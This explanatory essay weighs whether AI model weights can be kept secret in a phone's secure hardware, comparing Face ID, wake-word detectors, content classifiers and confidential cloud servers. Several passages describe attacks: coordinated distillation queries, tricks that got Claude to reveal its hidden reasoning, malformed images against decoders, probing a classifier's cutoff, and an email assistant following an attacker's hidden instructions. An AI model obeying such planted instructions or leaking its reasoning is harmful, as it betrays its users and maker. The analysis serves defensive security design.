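Anthropic defends against imitation mainly by looking for suspicious patterns, such as coordinated accounts sending thousands of variations of a question that might look ordinary on its own. It blocks such requests, bans the accounts and sometimes requires proof of identity. If an assistant runs entirely on a phone, its maker can't see these patterns unless the phone reports how its owner uses the assistant, and many owners would object.

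A phone could limit the number of answers it gives instead. At 20 tokens a second, one phone can write 1,728 answers of 1,000 tokens a day, so a hundred phones could produce 150,000 in less than a day. A limit of 200 answers a day per phone would inconvenience some customers and delay someone copying the model with a hundred phones by only about a week. The main deterrent to copying may be that a phone-sized model's answers are much less valuable for training another model than Claude's.

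The maker could also word the assistant's answers so that they are less useful for training a student model. The US agencies suggest that companies could secretly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

### Who chooses the input

A banking app can request a face match but can't supply the picture, which the phone's own camera takes and signs. An assistant, by contrast, takes its input from whoever is using it. Apple offers app developers a framework for working with its on-device models, which can interpret pictures as well as text.

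An attacker might use a malformed picture to exploit a fault in the software that decodes it. If that software runs in the secure hardware with the weights, the attacker may be able to read them. A designer could instead decode pictures in the ordinary operating system and pass only plain pixel values into the secure hardware. This would reduce the risk to the weights but expose the picture to the ordinary operating system.

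Attackers can use text to extract private information even when the software has no faults. Claude normally returns a reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the full text of its private reasoning in later requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. A face lock limits failed matches to prevent this kind of experimenting.

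Similar tricks might get the assistant to reveal instructions or conversations it can read, but they wouldn't normally get it to output its weights, because a language model doesn't receive its weights as text.

### Conversations and tools

The matcher's template takes up little space, and only the matcher needs to read it, but an assistant's record of a conversation grows with each exchange and must stay hidden from other apps that use the same assistant. If the assistant saved time by keeping the processed form of earlier requests, an unusually fast reply might reveal to one app that another had sent the same text.

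The assistant could discard everything after each answer. An app would then have to resend the whole conversation with the next question, and the assistant would have to process it again.

Giving an assistant tools also makes the effects of its answers harder to limit. A successful match has a few effects that the designers chose in advance, such as unlocking files. But an assistant with access to email might read a message containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follow them. The secure hardware would still protect the assistant's computation while it did so.

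The mail app would also stay on the ordinary side, where a compromised kernel could alter what the app sent to the assistant. A phone could require the owner to press a physical button before the assistant did anything risky, but if approval requests appear too often, people will stop reading them. These problems affect the user more than the secrecy of the weights, so a maker that cared only about its weights could let ordinary software operate the tools.

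### More trusted code and more updates

Apple's Secure Enclave runs a customised version of L4, a very small kernel. The face-matching software on top of it performs a fixed task. An assistant also needs code to turn text into tokens, manage conversations of different lengths and keep callers isolated from one another.

Suppose every thousand lines of trusted code have a 0.1 percent chance of containing a fault that exposes the weights. With *n* thousand lines, the chance of at least one such fault is

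1 − 0.999ⁿ

If code has an average of one fault per million lines, the chance of at least one fault is about 2 percent in 20,000 lines and 63 percent in a million. The fault rate is invented, and real faults aren't spread evenly, but the calculation shows why designers try to leave code outside the secure environment. One of the prototypes described earlier did this by keeping most of its accelerator driver in Linux.

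Updates create another problem. Apple ties some cryptographic keys to a hash of the Secure Enclave's operating system, so that different software can't use them. Since the A13 chip, a separate Boot Monitor has updated this hash whenever the Secure Enclave makes new code executable. On the iPhone XR, a new face network would apparently have needed new firmware, because the firmware contained the expected hash of the network's file. Updating both is manageable if the network rarely changes.

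Assistants change often. Anthropic's September report covers activity over about eight months and mentions Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, all versions of one Claude model. Apple's smaller on-device model improved noticeably in a year, with human graders preferring the 2026 version's answers on 45.6 percent of prompts and the 2025 version's on 23.3 percent.

A phone could treat the weights as signed data, so a new model wouldn't require new trusted code. It would have to reject older versions with known weaknesses, or somebody could reinstall one. A phone owner who wants to copy the model can still refuse the update, whereas a server operator can replace a model for everyone at once.

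### A tiny chatbot and a huge face matcher

A 5 MB chatbot would have 10 million weights at 4 bits each, and it would probably write badly. It would fit easily in the memory that a TEE can already protect. But it would accept any text, keep track of a conversation and answer any number of questions. Even with a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens, 1,000 tokens could carry up to 12,000 bits.

A 3 GB face matcher would be slow to start, since reading it from storage at 2 GB a second would take 1.5 seconds. The phone would have to keep it loaded or temporarily give it memory for each match. Otherwise the existing design would suit it well, because it would still take pictures from one trusted camera and return a yes or no, and the phone would still ask for the passcode after a few failures.

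Some real systems also fall between a matcher and an assistant. A wake-word detector listens for a phrase such as "Hey Siri". It is small and answers yes or no, and the secure side can control the microphone. But it has to listen all day, so anyone nearby can keep playing sounds to it. This does little harm, because a false detection only starts the assistant.

A small content classifier decides whether text is acceptable. Its answer may be a single bit, but its input can be any text, and an app may need to check thousands of messages. With unlimited tries, an attacker can learn much more from these one-bit answers. Suppose the classifier blocks texts that score above a secret cutoff between 0 and 1, and an attacker can write texts with any score. Each answer can halve the range where the cutoff could be, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. *Lossless Anti-Distillation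 Sampling* cites a 2020 study that copied text classifiers using random inputs. A classifier may also need frequent updates as people learn to evade it.

| | Fits in small protected memory | Narrow output | Fixed sensor | Few failed tries | No conversation or tools | Few updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone face matcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 GB face matcher | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
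| Wake-word detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Content classifier | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 MB chatbot | Yes | No | No | No | No | Depends on use |
| 3-billion-weight assistant | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A small model can also do part of an assistant's job. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) used 203,100 recorded calls to a large language model to train a 52.7 MB student that makes the same kinds of decision in a simulation. Training took less than half an hour on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The student needs a separate model with 0.6 billion weights to prepare its text in advance, so the whole system is larger than 52.7 MB. Still, a phone maker could put a specialised model like this inside the secure hardware and leave open-ended conversation outside.

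### Assistants in protected servers

Data centres already run assistant models in protected hardware, so an assistant's broad purpose doesn't rule out isolation. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices, and at first ran it only on its own chips. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, where Apple's most capable model handles complex reasoning and uses tools. NVIDIA supplies Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a customer's work from whoever runs the machine.

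Such a server has to prove what software it is running. Broadly, the hardware records a hash of the software and signs it with a key built into a chip. The user's device checks the signature and sends its encrypted request only if it recognises the software. The same check could protect a model's weights. The owner could store them encrypted in somebody else's data centre and release the decryption key only to approved software.

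Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* shows how much work it takes to run an assistant securely. Apple counts everything from the firmware to the application as trusted code, whereas the software in a phone's security processor is small and fixed. To limit the damage from a fault, a separate process reads each request first, and the system regularly restarts the software that runs the model. A separate isolated virtual machine holds the keys. The servers keep no user data after answering, and Apple promises to publish the software for outsiders to inspect.

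The system is still new on Google's servers. Apple said it would phase in the full protections there during a summer preview. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026).

Private Cloud Compute and Face ID also keep out different people.

| System | Who has the machine | What it mainly protects | Whom it must keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID | The phone's owner | The owner's template and data | Malicious software and thieves |
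| Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers | Google | Users' requests | Google, Apple's own staff and intruders |
| Confidential server running another company's model | The data-centre operator | Requests and, if the company chooses, weights | The operator and intruders |
| Protected assistant on a phone | The customer | The maker's weights | The customer, as well as malicious software and thieves |

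In its announcement, Apple promises to protect users' data but makes no promise about the weights. Users don't have the machine that holds them, so they can't open it or attach equipment to its memory. Google could, but it has a contract and a reputation to protect, and Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could expose user data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers' hardware. Apple can't supervise a phone this way after selling it.

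Protecting users' requests can make it harder to stop someone from copying the model, even when it runs on a server. If nobody at the company can read the requests, nobody can search them for the repeated questions that reveal copying. The company would have to rely on other signs, such as the number of requests from an account, or run its detection software inside the protected system.
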